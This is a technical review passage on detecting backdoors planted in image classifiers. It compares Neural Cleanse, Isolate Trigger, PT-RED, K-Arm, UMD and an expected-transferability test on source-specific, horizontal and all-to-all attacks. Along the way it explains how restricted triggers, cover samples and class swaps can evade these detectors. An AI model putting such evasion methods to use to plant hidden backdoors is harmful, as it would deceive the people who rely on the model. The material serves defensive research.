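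A different threshold wouldn't have helped, because at one that caught 95% of the targets, Neural Cleanse would also have flagged 95.3% of the clean labels, no better than choosing labels at random. Tang and colleagues ran the same test on another 1,376 GTSRB models whose triggers worked on every class. For those models, catching 95% of the targets meant flagging only 9.4% of the clean labels. That is still about four false flags per model, but the norms clearly helped distinguish targets from clean labels.

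The results were similar on CIFAR-10, with 320 models of each kind. At the threshold that caught 95% of the targets, Neural Cleanse flagged 5.4% of the clean labels when the trigger worked on every class and 92.5% when it was source-specific. This is some of the best evidence for the inversion failure, because the experiment compares many restricted and unrestricted backdoors on the same datasets. Each infected model had only one target label, so masking can't explain the difference.

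Tang and colleagues' detector did much better. At the same 95% detection rate, it flagged 0.15% of the clean labels on GTSRB and none on CIFAR-10. But it looks for two distinct groups of images within a class in the training data, so a defender without the poisoned images can't use it this way.

### One source class and one target

Li, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, found the same weakness with triggers that people can hardly see. One trigger was text hidden in the lowest bits of the pixel values. The other three were computed patterns, each with a different limit: overall strength (the L2 norm), the number of changed pixels (L0) or the largest change to any pixel (L∞).

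They tested the three computed patterns on GTSRB with a backdoor that sent every class to label 28. They then tested all four triggers with one that sent class 4 to label 7. The table lists the labels that their version of Neural Cleanse flagged.

| Trigger | Every class to label 28 | Class 4 to label 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | Not tested | 0, 1, 2 |
| L2 pattern | 28 | 0, 1, 2 |
| L0 pattern | 0, 28 | 0, 1 |
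| L∞ pattern | 11, 28 | 0, 1, 2 |

Neural Cleanse flagged the correct label in all three unrestricted models and in none of the four restricted ones. The restricted attacks worked on 94% to 97% of triggered images of class 4, so those models did contain working backdoors. Any effect the triggers had on other classes was too weak to expose label 7.

Four different triggers produced almost the same list of false flags, which suggests that labels 0, 1 and 2 were easy to reach in these models whatever the attacker did. Labels 0 and 2 were also false flags in models with unrestricted backdoors, label 0 with the L0 pattern and label 2 with an ordinary white square.

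The experiment is much smaller than Tang and colleagues' and less well controlled. Each entry comes from a single model, and the target changed from 28 to 7 along with the number of source classes. Label 7 might simply have been harder to detect. But the results agree with those from the 1,376 models, and they show that the three computed patterns were not too faint for Neural Cleanse to detect when they worked on every class.

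### Triggers that depend on a shared feature

An attacker can also restrict a trigger to pictures with an ordinary feature that many classes share, rather than to certain source classes. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) gives a face-recognition example in which the trigger is a pair of sunglasses and the feature is a smile. The model identifies anyone as an administrator if they wear the sunglasses and smile, but recognises people correctly if they wear the sunglasses without smiling.

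This attack is called a horizontal class backdoor because its trigger works across all classes, but only on some images in each. In the source-specific attacks above, the trigger is meant to work on every image of a source class.

This causes the same difficulty for label-wide inversion. If 30% of each person's images show a smile, the planted trigger causes at most about 30% of images to be classified as the target label, far below the 99% the search requires. Searching one source class at a time doesn't help, because the trigger also fails on most images within each class.

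Ma and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits, faces, traffic signs and medical images. They report that none of eleven defences, including Neural Cleanse, was robust against it, and they attribute this to the defences' reliance on statistics computed for whole classes. An unusual trigger can't explain the failure, because the trigger was a plain white square in a fixed position, which Neural Cleanse should find easily in an all-to-one backdoor.

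The search could still expose such a backdoor in two ways. It can add anything to the picture, so it might produce a pattern that the model treats as both the square and the smile. The size of that pattern would depend on the feature, and rain is probably harder to imitate than a smile. The defender could also run the search only on pictures that share a feature. If all the people in them were smiling, the trigger would work on every picture and the target's norm should fall. But the defender would have to guess the feature, and the attacker has many to choose from.

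### Isolate Trigger

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Isolate Trigger*, claim to detect both source-specific and horizontal backdoors. They argue that older inversion methods tend to reconstruct the target class itself, such as parts of the target person's face, instead of the trigger. Their method doesn't search for a pattern that leads to a particular label. Its first stage works as follows:

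1. Take a clean image and compute a change that makes the model less confident in the image's true class, without choosing a new label.
2. Apply the change and record which label the model gives.
3. Count the results separately for each true class, and use a clustering algorithm to separate the labels that appear often from those that appear rarely.

If images of one class often change to the same label, the method flags that label as a suspected target. Because it counts results for each source class separately, classes unaffected by the trigger can't dilute the result for a class that is affected. It also doesn't need to measure or compare the norms of reconstructed triggers, and it is faster because it doesn't repeat the search for every possible target. On PubFig, with 83 people, the first stage took 0.53 seconds per image, compared with 250 seconds for Neural Cleanse.

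The second stage tries to recover the trigger more accurately. It changes the image in different places and measures how strongly the suspect model's output responds. It then subtracts the response of a second model, which the defender trains on their own clean images. Sun and colleagues expect the features of the true class to produce the strongest response, the trigger a weaker one and noise the weakest, so they restrict the reconstruction to places with an intermediate response. This stage took 541 seconds per image on PubFig, so they run it only for classes flagged as suspicious in the first stage.

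The second model raises a problem that PoisHygiene also has, since both methods need a clean reference model. Sun and colleagues assume the defender has only a small amount of clean data. A classifier trained on so little data may respond to an image quite differently from the suspect model for reasons unrelated to any backdoor.

Their main test of restricted backdoors used two attacks on PubFig. One was CASSOCK, a source-specific attack that uses differently designed triggers for the poisoned images and the cover samples. The other was their version of the horizontal backdoor. The table gives each method's true-positive rate, which is the share of infected labels it found.

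| Method | CASSOCK | Horizontal backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, with an improved search | 95% | 72% |
| Isolate Trigger, first stage only | 98% | 99% |
| Isolate Trigger, both stages | 99% | 99% |

Isolate Trigger's detection rates are high, but so are Neural Cleanse's. Neural Cleanse found 95% of the targets here, compared with 6.5% in Tang and colleagues' source-specific models. Either the improved search made an enormous difference or this version of CASSOCK was much easier to detect. In both cases, Isolate Trigger's lead of four percentage points is weak evidence that it has solved the dilution problem.

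The horizontal backdoor also differs from the one that Ma and colleagues describe, in which a smile only allows a separate trigger to work. Sun and colleagues say that the smile itself was the trigger. A smile that is itself the trigger can affect images of any class, so this backdoor may be easier to detect, which could also explain why Neural Cleanse found 72% of the targets.

There is less evidence on ordinary source-specific backdoors. Sun and colleagues mention turning their square-patch attack into one, but they list it in their results only as *BadNets* and discuss it as a case the older methods were designed to handle. The clearest test is a PubFig model with four triggers. Each trigger had its own target, and all four also sent a small group of classes to label 0. Isolate Trigger found 89.4% of the infected labels.

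It is unclear from that average how often Isolate Trigger found label 0, the only source-specific target. If the five targets counted equally, it could have found the other four every time and label 0 in only 47% of cases. It might equally have missed some of the others. Repairing the model reduced every attack's success rate to below 3%, which suggests that the method recovered something useful about each one.

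False alarms are harder to judge. Sun and colleagues report 99% accuracy for both stages on the two PubFig attacks, which still allows nearly one mistake per model because each model has 83 labels. Only one of those labels is the target, so a detector that never flagged anything would be about 98.8% accurate.

Isolate Trigger also reconstructs patterns from clean models. These patterns made the models assign 81% of images to one label on MNIST, 74% on GTSRB and 90% on PubFig. Sun and colleagues treat them as natural backdoors and recommend repairing them, but a user looking for tampering would count them as false alarms.

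All these rates come from the developers' own experiments. The most useful independent check would be to run Isolate Trigger on models like Tang and colleagues' 1,376, each with a single source-specific backdoor trained using cover samples, and on clean models trained for the same task.

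## Testing every source–target pair

Label-wide inversion fails on these backdoors because it needs a trigger that also works on classes the planted trigger doesn't affect. Pairwise inversion avoids this by testing one source class at a time. For every pair of source class and label, it searches for the smallest trigger that sends images of that class to that label. By Observation 1, the trigger for an infected pair is no larger than the planted one.

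### Why the small trigger reappears

In the ten-class sign classifier with the cyclic mapping, a pairwise search from class 3 to label 4 uses only images on which the planted trigger works, so it can shrink the pattern to about the trigger's size. A full scan gives 90 norms, ten of which are small. If the backdoor were instead source-specific, from class 3 to label 0, one of the 90 norms would be small.

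With one trigger, the small norms stay in the minority no matter how many labels the attacker targets. In a model with K classes, the trigger can infect at most K of the K(K − 1) source–target pairs, which is 11% of them with ten classes and 2.4% with 43. Separate triggers don't have this limit. With ten classes, three triggers with one target each infect 27 of the 90 pairs. That is 30%, the same as the share of labels that are targets, so pairwise inversion alone doesn't reduce the masking that separate triggers cause.

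Wang, Yao and colleagues tried the repair on an MNIST model with a single infected pair. They report that the modified Neural Cleanse detected and removed the backdoor, but give no figures. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis tested pairwise inversion much more thoroughly with PT-RED, their detector for faint triggers. PT-RED treats a trigger as a change added to the pixel values rather than a patch that replaces them. For each pair, the search starts with no change and gradually raises the probability of label t until the model assigns that label to 80% of the source images. Stopping there keeps the change small without a penalty on its size.

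They trained 25 CIFAR-10 models of each kind and compared PT-RED with Neural Cleanse, using the same 80% target for both.

| Models | Flagged by PT-RED | Flagged by Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| One source class, four-pixel trigger | 92% | 36% |
| One source class, faint checkerboard | 92% | 16% |
| Every other class, faint checkerboard | 100% | 100% |
| Clean | 0% | 16% |

The table counts an infected model as detected only if the method identified the right target and, for PT-RED, a correct source class as well. Switching Neural Cleanse's measure of trigger size to the L2 norm raised its detection rates for one source class to 56% and 64%, but the method then flagged 28% of the clean models.

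PT-RED uses a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail, instead of the MAD. It takes the reciprocals of the 90 sizes and fits the distribution to the lowest 81, leaving out the top nine because a backdoor with one target can infect up to nine pairs. It then calculates the probability that the highest of 90 values drawn from this distribution would reach the observed maximum, and flags the model if that probability is below 5%. When Xiang, Miller and Kesidis fitted the distribution to all 90 values instead, detection fell to between 44% and 52% in the three infected groups, because a few infected pairs stretched the fitted tail enough that their own values no longer looked unusual.

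### The number of searches

A model with ten classes needs 90 pairwise searches, one with 43 needs 1,806, and one with 1,000 needs 999,000. Wang, Yao and colleagues say that searching every pair multiplies the computation by the number of labels. They suggest that a divide-and-conquer search could reduce that factor to the logarithm of the number of labels, but they don't describe the algorithm and leave its evaluation to future work.

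Such a search might not work. One version would test each half of the source classes as a group, keep the half with the smaller trigger, and split it again. But a group of five classes with one true source still contains four that the trigger doesn't move to the target label, so the same dilution that makes label-wide inversion fail could hide the source.

But pairwise searches can take less compute than their number suggests, because each one uses images of a single class. Suppose the defender has n images per class and every search takes T steps. A label-wide scan runs K searches on (K − 1)n images each, while a pairwise scan runs K(K − 1) searches on n images each. Both process nTK(K − 1) images in total. In practice, PT-RED took 698 seconds per CIFAR-10 model and Neural Cleanse took 912, because moving many classes at once takes more steps. The higher estimate by Wang, Yao and colleagues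 would apply if every search took the same amount of compute, however many classes it covered.

The total still grows roughly with the square of the number of classes. Xiang and colleagues report that UMD takes about 0.3 hours per model on CIFAR-10, 2.5 hours on GTSRB and 4.3 hours on Imagenette, using one graphics card. The Imagenette time is nearly three minutes per pair. At that rate, the 999,000 pairs of a full ImageNet model would take more than five years.

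### Spending time on the promising pairs

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, avoid most of this cost by not finishing every search. The name refers to a problem in which a gambler faces K slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide a limited number of plays between the best machine so far and the others. In their scanner, each "arm" is one trigger search. A model with N labels has N label-wide arms and N(N − 1) pairwise ones. The scanner works as follows:

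1. Run every search for two rounds. A round ends when the search finds a smaller trigger that still works on more than 99% of the images, or gives up after a fixed number of attempts.
2. Score each search by how quickly its trigger has been shrinking and how small it is now. The speed counts for more at first, when all the triggers are large, and the size counts for more later.
3. With a probability of 70%, continue the search with the highest score for another round. Otherwise, continue one chosen at random.
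4. Stop when a trigger is small enough or the time runs out.

The random choices matter because the early trigger sizes are unreliable. Shen and colleagues followed 400 backdoored models from the TrojAI programme. The true target had the smallest trigger in only 60% to 70% of them after the first two rounds, but in around 90% as the scheduling continued. A scanner that kept only the labels with the smallest triggers after a few steps would have discarded some of the true targets.

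Even two rounds for each of a million searches would take too long on ImageNet, so K-Arm first discards unlikely pairs without any inversion. Poisoned training images contain ordinary features of their source class, and the model partly associates those features with the target label. The target therefore tends to score fairly high even on clean images of the source class. K-Arm keeps a pair only if the target is among the top 25% of labels for at least 90% of the source images. In three rounds of TrojAI tests, this step reduced the average scanning time from 1,773 to 138 seconds per model, while accuracy fell from 79% to 78%.

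An attacker who controls the training can suppress these telltale scores. Shen and colleagues tried this on ten CIFAR-10 models. At a moderate strength, their method lowered K-Arm's detection rate from 100% to 70%, but it also lowered the models' accuracy on clean images from 80.0% to 71.4%.

### Clean pairs that look infected

Pairwise inversion creates a new difficulty because natural backdoors give some clean pairs very small triggers too. Shen and colleagues found one in a clean TrojAI model that classifies invented traffic signs. A small pattern made the model misclassify one class of sign as another that looked much like it, and the pattern resembled the symbol in the middle of the second sign. Label-wide inversion mostly misses such cases for the same reason it misses source-specific backdoors, while pairwise inversion finds both.

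Xiang and colleagues measured the consequences with a simplified version of UMD. It ran pairwise inversion on CIFAR-10 models, applied the MAD directly to the reciprocals of all 90 sizes, and adjusted the threshold for the number of pairs. It flagged all 40 attacked models, but also all ten clean ones.

For 90 pairs, lowering the intended false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% raises the adjusted threshold from about 3.25 to 4.24, but the simplified version still flagged every clean model at the higher threshold. Xiang and colleagues say that an even higher threshold might separate the two groups, but a defender with one unknown model couldn't tell where to set it.

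PT-RED partly corrects for natural backdoors. If a model already confuses two classes on clean images, the search finds a smaller perturbation for that pair. PT-RED estimates how much the confusion reduces the perturbation and adds that amount back. However, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis acknowledge that two classes can be very similar even if the model rarely confuses them, and the correction doesn't help with such pairs.

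K-Arm instead checks for symmetry. If a model's features for cats and dogs are similar, a small change to an image should make the model classify a cat as a dog, and a similarly small change should do the reverse. A planted backdoor usually works in only one direction. K-Arm therefore searches both ways and favours pairs where one direction needs a much smaller change than the other. Adding this check to the faster version of K-Arm raised its average accuracy in the same TrojAI rounds from 78% to 89%.

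An attacker could probably get around the symmetry check by swapping classes. With A = {(0, 1), (1, 0)}, a single trigger sends class 0 to label 1 and class 1 to label 0. Both directions would have small triggers, so the pair would look natural. The same trick would work for an all-to-all backdoor made entirely of swaps.

K-Arm also needs a threshold for trigger size, set in advance. Shen and colleagues flag a model if its smallest trigger is below 300 on TrojAI models or 350 on ImageNet. They tested different thresholds on 40 TrojAI models, half of which they knew to be backdoored. A defender who has only the suspect model can't test thresholds this way.

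### Transferability

UMD relies on infected pairs in one attack sharing a trigger. If inversion recovers that trigger from one infected pair, the trigger should also work on the others. A natural backdoor depends on a resemblance between two particular classes, so its trigger is less likely to work on other pairs.

The transferability from one source–target pair (s, t) to another pair (s′, t′) is the share of class s′ images that the classifier labels t′ when they carry the trigger reconstructed for (s, t). It isn't symmetric, so UMD measures both directions. Ten classes give 90 pairs and 90 × 89 = 8,010 transferability values.

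The table gives invented values for a model with four classes and the cyclic backdoor {(0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 0)}. It includes two of the eight clean pairs, one of which, (2, 1), is a natural backdoor. Each row is a reconstructed trigger, and each column is a pair on which the defender tests it.

| Trigger made for | (0, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 3) | (3, 0) | (2, 1), clean | (3, 1), clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
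| (0, 1) | – | 92% | 90% | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| (1, 2) | 94% | – | 92% | 90% | 3% | 4% |
| (2, 3) | 92% | 94% | – | 92% | 2% | 3% |
| (3, 0) | 90% | 92% | 94% | – | 3% | 3% |
| (2, 1), clean | 40% | 2% | 3% | 4% | – | 30% |
| (3, 1), clean | 50% | 4% | 5% | 6% | 45% | – |

The four infected pairs form a block of high values. The trigger for (2, 1) also sends some images of classes 0 and 3 to label 1, probably because it contains features of class 1, but it does almost nothing for the other targets. Triggers for clean pairs with the same target can transfer this way, and Xiang and colleagues found that the problem gets worse if the inversion uses many images.

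### What the theorem guarantees

Xiang and colleagues consider a set of pairs with one target per source class, and a trigger that is as effective as possible for one of those pairs. They prove that this trigger gives the lowest possible error on the remaining pairs if and only if it is also as effective as possible for the whole set. In a perfect attack, the planted trigger meets this condition for the infected pairs, so transferability from one infected pair to another is at least as high as from an infected pair to a clean one.

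This guarantee depends on ideal conditions:

- The attack succeeds perfectly, so the model handles triggered images of the infected pairs as well as any classifier of its kind could.
- The inversion is optimal and recovers a trigger that works for the whole set, like the planted one.
- One combination of trigger and classifier can be the best for every pair in the set at the same time.

The second condition is hard to meet. Inversion can find a pattern unlike the planted trigger, as it did in the two Trojan models, and such a pattern may work for one pair without transferring to the rest.

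Even under these conditions, "at least as high" allows a tie. The theorem also doesn't cover transfer between two clean pairs, which are the only pairs in an unattacked model, so the false alarm rate has to be measured experimentally.

### Choosing a group of pairs

UMD uses transferability to choose the group of pairs most likely to share a backdoor. No two pairs in the group may have the same source class, as in any attack with one trigger. The score H of a group is the difference between two numbers:

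- For each pair in the group, UMD averages its transferability to and from the other members. The first number is the lowest of these averages.
- For each pair outside the group, UMD averages the transferability from all the members to it. The second number is the highest of these averages.

A good group has high transferability within it and low transferability to everything outside it. The next table gives H for four groups in the example, assuming that the six clean pairs left out of the first table score no higher than the two clean pairs included.

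| Group | Inside | Outside | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), (1, 2) | 93 | 92 | 1 |
| (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3) | 92 | 92 | 0 |
| (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 0) | 92 | 3 | 89 |
| (0, 1), (1, 2), (3, 0), (2, 1) | 9 | 70 | −60 |

The first number is highest for the smallest group, so UMD would often stop at two pairs if it used only that number. The second number penalises leaving out infected pairs. Replacing (2, 3) with the natural backdoor lowers the score sharply, because the natural backdoor transfers poorly and (2, 3) still responds to most of the triggers.

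Trying every possible group would take too long, so UMD starts with two pairs that transfer well, repeatedly adds the pair that gives the highest H, and keeps the group size with the best score. It does this from five starting points in case one leads to a poor group.

The grouping reduces false positives. Xiang and colleagues also tested a version without it, which flagged pairs by size and then checked only whether each one transferred unusually well to at least one other pair. This version flagged six of the ten clean CIFAR-10 models, while the full method flagged one.

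### The final test

UMD always selects a group, even in a clean model, so it still has to test whether the group's triggers are unusually small. If z is the size of a pair's reconstructed trigger, the score is:

r = (median of 1/z in the group − median of 1/z outside it) / (1.4826 × MAD outside it)

UMD calculates the MAD only from the unselected pairs, so infected pairs can't inflate it if the selection is correct. UMD then uses the adjusted threshold, with N set to the number of unselected pairs.

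Suppose the four infected pairs in the example have norms of 14, 15, 16 and 17, and the eight clean pairs have norms of 20, 50, 55, 60, 64, 70, 78 and 90. The 20 belongs to the natural backdoor (2, 1). The median reciprocal is 0.0646 for the infected pairs and 0.0161 for the clean pairs, and the MAD of the clean pairs' reciprocals is 0.00268. The score is therefore 12.2, far above the threshold of 2.49 for eight clean pairs.

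If the natural backdoor were judged alone against the same clean pairs, it would score 8.5 and trigger a false alarm. UMD avoids this by using the group's median. In a clean model, one natural backdoor in a group of three or four wouldn't raise the median enough to trigger a false alarm, but several that transfer to one another could.

### UMD's results

Xiang and colleagues tested UMD on the same 280 backdoored models and 30 clean ones as Neural Cleanse. They ran it twice on each model, once with PT-RED's inversion and once with Neural Cleanse's, and flagged the model if either run did. The table gives the share of models flagged. The number in brackets is the average share of infected pairs that UMD identified in the attacked models it flagged.

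| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | 90% (93%) | 95% (90%) | 90% (96%) |
| Fewest pairs (2, 20 or 3) | 90% (92%) | 80% (72%) | 75% (87%) |
| More pairs (5, 30 or 5) | 95% (100%) | 90% (83%) | 80% (75%) |
| Nearly all classes (8, 40 or 8) | 85% (88%) | 90% (79%) | 80% (70%) |
| All-to-all | 95% (98%) | 100% (86%) | 100% (65%) |
| Average over attacks | 91% | 91% | 85% |
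| Clean models | 10% | 10% | 20% |

Detection hardly depends on the mapping, as a fix for the inversion failure should ensure. UMD identified the fewest pairs in the all-to-all models on Imagenette, and Xiang and colleagues think natural backdoors are the reason. Weak poisoning also makes pairs harder to identify. With only 1,500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, UMD flagged all ten all-to-all models but found 70% of their infected pairs.

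Altogether, UMD wrongly flagged four of the 30 clean models, or 13%. Running two tests on each model may account for much of the excess over the intended 5%, because two independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would together flag 9.75% of clean models.

The identified pairs can also be used to repair the model. Xiang and colleagues applied unlearning to CIFAR-10 models with two, five, eight and ten infected pairs, pasting each reconstructed trigger onto images of its source class only. The average attack success rate fell to 11.2% or less for every type of attack, and accuracy on clean images fell by less than two percentage points.

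Comparing UMD with K-Arm requires care because their false alarm rates differed. Xiang and colleagues used the labelled models to set K-Arm's threshold so that it flagged about 5% of the clean ones. They also report UMD's results at a stricter setting, where it flagged two of the 30 clean models (7%), which makes the comparison fairer.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette | Clean models flagged |
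|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMD, usual setting | 91% | 91% | 85% | 13% |
| UMD, strict setting | 89% | 89% | 75% | 7% |
| K-Arm | 74% | 87% | 77% | About 5% |
| PT-RED | 41% | 51% | 27% | 43% |

At similar false alarm rates, UMD detects clearly more backdoored models than K-Arm on CIFAR-10, and the two are about equal on GTSRB and Imagenette. UMD's main advantage is that it doesn't need labelled models. K-Arm did well even though it was not designed for several targets, because each infected pair is in effect a source-specific backdoor, and finding one is enough to flag the model.

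PT-RED did much worse than in its developers' own tests. It flagged eight of the ten clean GTSRB models, a higher rate than for models with any type of attack on that dataset. Xiang and colleagues attribute its poor performance to its assumption that an attack has a single target label. That can't be the whole explanation, because PT-RED leaves the K − 1 most suspicious pairs out of its fit, and an attack with one trigger infects at most K pairs. The type of trigger probably matters too. More than 40% of the attacked models had a patch as the trigger, and Xiang, Miller and Kesidis had already found that their additive search works on patches only if it runs inside the network instead of on the pixels.

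### Harder cases for UMD

The results so far come from UMD's developers, who also tested it against several attacks that might defeat it, using ten CIFAR-10 models per attack. UMD detected all ten models with invisible triggers that vary from image to image. It also detected all ten with three separate triggers, after the developers changed it to select five groups of pairs instead of one. With these groups, UMD correctly identified 28 of the 30 triggers, and two groups were false alarms.

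The extended method can therefore avoid masking, but it still needs clean pairs for comparison. If an attacker gives each of the ten labels its own trigger, all 90 pairs are infected, leaving no clean pairs for calculating the median and MAD.

Clean-label attacks had the lowest detection rate, at 60%. In these, the attacker adds the trigger to training images that already belong to the target class, so every label in the poisoned data is correct.

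For attacks with a single infected pair, UMD detected eight of ten models, even though a method based on transfer between infected pairs should have nothing to find when there is only one. It worked because the trigger also made the models misclassify images from other classes as the target label, in some cases more than 80% of a class's images. These accidental pairs formed a group with the planted one.

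An attacker can remove most of that leakage with cover samples, as Tang and colleagues did on GTSRB. The UMD paper doesn't mention cover samples in its single-pair attacks. Without much leakage, the infected pair's trigger would transfer to almost no other pairs, and UMD might select a group that excludes the infected pair. Even if the group included it, a single small trigger among three or more would barely change the median. UMD may therefore be most likely to miss the most carefully restricted backdoors, which are also among the hardest for label-wide inversion to find.

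## Judging a label without comparing it to the others

Pairwise inversion gives a scanner more norms to compare, but the comparison still needs enough clean ones. A two-class model may have none, and its anomaly index is always 0.67. The norms themselves are also ambiguous. If they are 20 and 60, an attacker may have planted a small trigger for the first label, or 20 may be ordinary for this task and the second label unusually hard to reach. If they are 15 and 16, both labels might be infected, or neither. Searching by pairs doesn't help, because two classes have only two source-target pairs, and these give the same searches as the two labels.

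The alternative is to test each label against a standard that doesn't depend on the other labels. One such standard is a threshold on the trigger norm, but the threshold would have to change with the task. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, found that norms generally separated infected labels from clean ones within a dataset, but not across datasets. For example, images of 96 by 96 pixels produced larger norms than images of 32 by 32, for both infected and clean labels.

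### Expected transferability

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis instead measure how well a trigger reconstructed from one image works on others. In a clean model, the smallest change that makes the model misclassify an image depends on that image and often fails on others. In a backdoored model, the smallest change for many images resembles the planted trigger, so it works on other images too.

For a two-class model, they define expected transferability, or ET, in three steps:

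1. The solution set of an image x contains every change that makes the model misclassify x and is at most ε larger than the smallest such change. The number ε stands for the imprecision of the search.
2. The transferable set of x contains every image with the same label as x that at least one change in the solution set also causes the model to misclassify.
3. The ET of a class is the probability that Y belongs to the transferable set of X, where X and Y are two random images of that class.

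A high ET for class 0 means that label 1 is probably a target. To estimate ET, the defender takes 20 clean images of class 0, runs the search on one of them and applies the result to the other 19. The defender repeats this from new random starting points until four runs in a row add no image to the transferable set. The estimate is the average share of the other images that end up in the set. The detector flags label 1 if this estimate exceeds one half.

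The search can vary. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis used the search from their earlier detector, PT-RED, to look for faint patterns added to the pixels, and the search from Neural Cleanse to look for patches.

### Why the threshold is one half

Suppose the same kind of change can move four images to the other class, but the images need changes of size 1, 2, 3 and 4. The change for the third image also works on the first two, but not on the fourth. Transfer works in only one direction in each pair, so it succeeds in six of the 12 ordered pairs and the ET is one half. Real images often need quite different changes, and transfer then fails in both directions, which lowers the ET.

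The general formula follows from counting. Let P₂ be the probability that transfer between two random images works both ways, and P₀ the probability that it works neither way. Adding the probability of transfer from X to Y to the probability of transfer from Y to X counts the two-way cases twice and the one-way cases once, so the sum is 1 + P₂ − P₀. The two probabilities are equal because X and Y come from the same class, which gives:

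ET = ½ + ½ (P₂ − P₀)

The ET therefore exceeds one half exactly when two-way transfer is more common than no transfer. The formula doesn't involve the image size, the dataset or the type of network.

In a clean model, two-way transfer should be rare, because it requires one change that is close to the smallest possible for both images. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis prove that P₂ approaches zero as ε does. They also expect P₀ to be above one half. To check this, they took 50 pairs of images for each of six clean models and found that it usually took a larger change to make a model misclassify both images than to make it misclassify either one alone.

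They prove that a backdoored model's ET is 1 if the trigger works on every image and has size at most ε. The trigger then belongs to every image's solution set.

These two guarantees conflict, because one requires a small ε and the other requires ε to be at least as large as the trigger. The proof that P₂ approaches zero also doesn't assume a clean model. Taken literally, it implies that a perfect search would keep the ET from exceeding one half even in a backdoored model. The detector therefore relies on the search being slightly imprecise, and only experiments can show whether real searches are imprecise by the right amount.

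### Results on two-class models

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis made 145 two-class tasks from six image datasets, including one for every pair of CIFAR-10 classes. They trained 250 backdoored models and 145 clean ones. In the table, a backdoored model counts as detected only if the method found all its targets.

| Trigger and matching search | Backdoored models detected | Clean models wrongly flagged |
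|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern added to the pixels | 136 of 145 (94%) | 0 of 145 |
| Small patch | 103 of 105 (98%) | 14 of 145 (10%) |

In 170 of the backdoored models, both labels were targets, each with its own trigger. The method found both targets in 163 of them. These models have no clean label, so comparing the labels with each other could not have worked.

A defender who doesn't know the type of trigger would have to run both searches and accept the 10% false alarm rate of the patch search. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis suspect that some classes have a distinctive feature small enough to fit in a patch. Such a feature is a natural backdoor, and it produces a high ET because it transfers between images.

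The detector still depends on inversion. In one of the models it missed, inversion returned a pattern that looked nothing like the planted trigger, so the pattern didn't transfer.

With only two images per class, the method still caught about 80% of the backdoored models on the CIFAR-10 tasks with faint patterns, and its false alarm rate was below 10%.

### Several targets in larger models

With more than two classes, the detector tests label t by pooling the images from all other classes and estimating the pool's ET. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis compared this with PT-RED on ten tasks, each made of five random CIFAR-10 classes. They also tested a version of PT-RED that uses the MAD.

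| Detector | One target | Two targets | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected transferability | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| PT-RED | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| PT-RED with the MAD | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

All three detectors used the same search algorithm and three clean images per class, so masking probably caused the drop for PT-RED. A second trigger doesn't affect the ET test in the same way, because the test never uses one label's score to judge another.

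They also planted one, two or three backdoors in models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. The highest ET of any label was between 0.65 and 0.99 in the nine backdoored models and at most 0.27 in the three clean ones. The highest ET is enough to show that a model is infected, but not whether the method found every target.

The method can be slow for models with many classes. In the worst case, computation grows with the cube of the number of classes and the square of the number of images per class. The method needs less computation in practice because the transferable sets usually stop growing early, and with many classes the defender can use one image per class or fewer.

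### One trigger with source-dependent targets

In all these tests with several targets, each target had its own trigger, and in the larger models each trigger was meant to work on every other class. The results therefore don't cover all-to-all backdoors, which the method is unlikely to find because it pools the images.

Suppose a trigger sends a share s of the pooled images to label t, and transfer occurs only between images on which the trigger works. The trigger works on both of two random images with probability s², so the ET is s², which exceeds one half only if s is above 71%. With ten classes, an all-to-all backdoor gives an ET of about 0.01. A trigger that sends five of the nine other classes to the label gives 0.31, and one that sends seven gives 0.60. Leakage and ordinary transfer would raise these values, but the all-to-all value is far below one half. The pooled test is diluted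 in the same way as label-wide inversion, though it can still detect a trigger that leaves out two of the nine classes.

A two-class model is an exception. If one trigger swaps the two classes, each label has only one possible source class and the trigger works on all of it, so the ET should be high for both labels. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis didn't test this, because they gave the two backdoors in a model visibly different triggers.

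For larger models, a defender could estimate the ET separately for each source class and target. The argument for a threshold of one half still applies, because it requires only two images of the same class and a fixed target. This test could find a single infected pair, unlike UMD, which looks for transfer between pairs of classes.

False alarms would be a problem, however. The patch search wrongly flagged 10% of clean two-class models, or about 5% of pairs if the two pairs in a model are independent. At that rate, about 99% of clean ten-class models would have at least one false alarm among their 90 pairs. The search for faint patterns raised no false alarms in 290 clean pairs, so it might do much better.

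### Thresholds learned from reference models

A defender can also learn the standard from models known to be clean or backdoored. K-Arm's limit on trigger size is a simple example. A more elaborate method is to train many "shadow" models, some with backdoors and some without, and then train a classifier to tell them apart. This classifier classifies each suspect model by itself, so masking need not arise. The shadow models could also include ones with all-to-all and source-specific backdoors.

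Training shadow models is demanding for a defender who starts with only the suspect model. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) point out in *MM-BD* that it takes a lot of computation and a relatively large number of clean images. The second classifier may also miss types of trigger that the shadow models didn't contain. Wang and colleagues tested one such method, META, only on CIFAR-10, because applying it to their other datasets would have taken more than 24 hours.

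The TrojAI programme shows what detectors can do when developers have reference models. It gave researchers datasets and ran a public leaderboard through NIST. Reese and colleagues identify weight analysis as one of the two main approaches that came out of the programme. It looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running any images through the model. Weight analysis is fast and worked best on small models when reference models were available, but it became much less effective on large, complex models.

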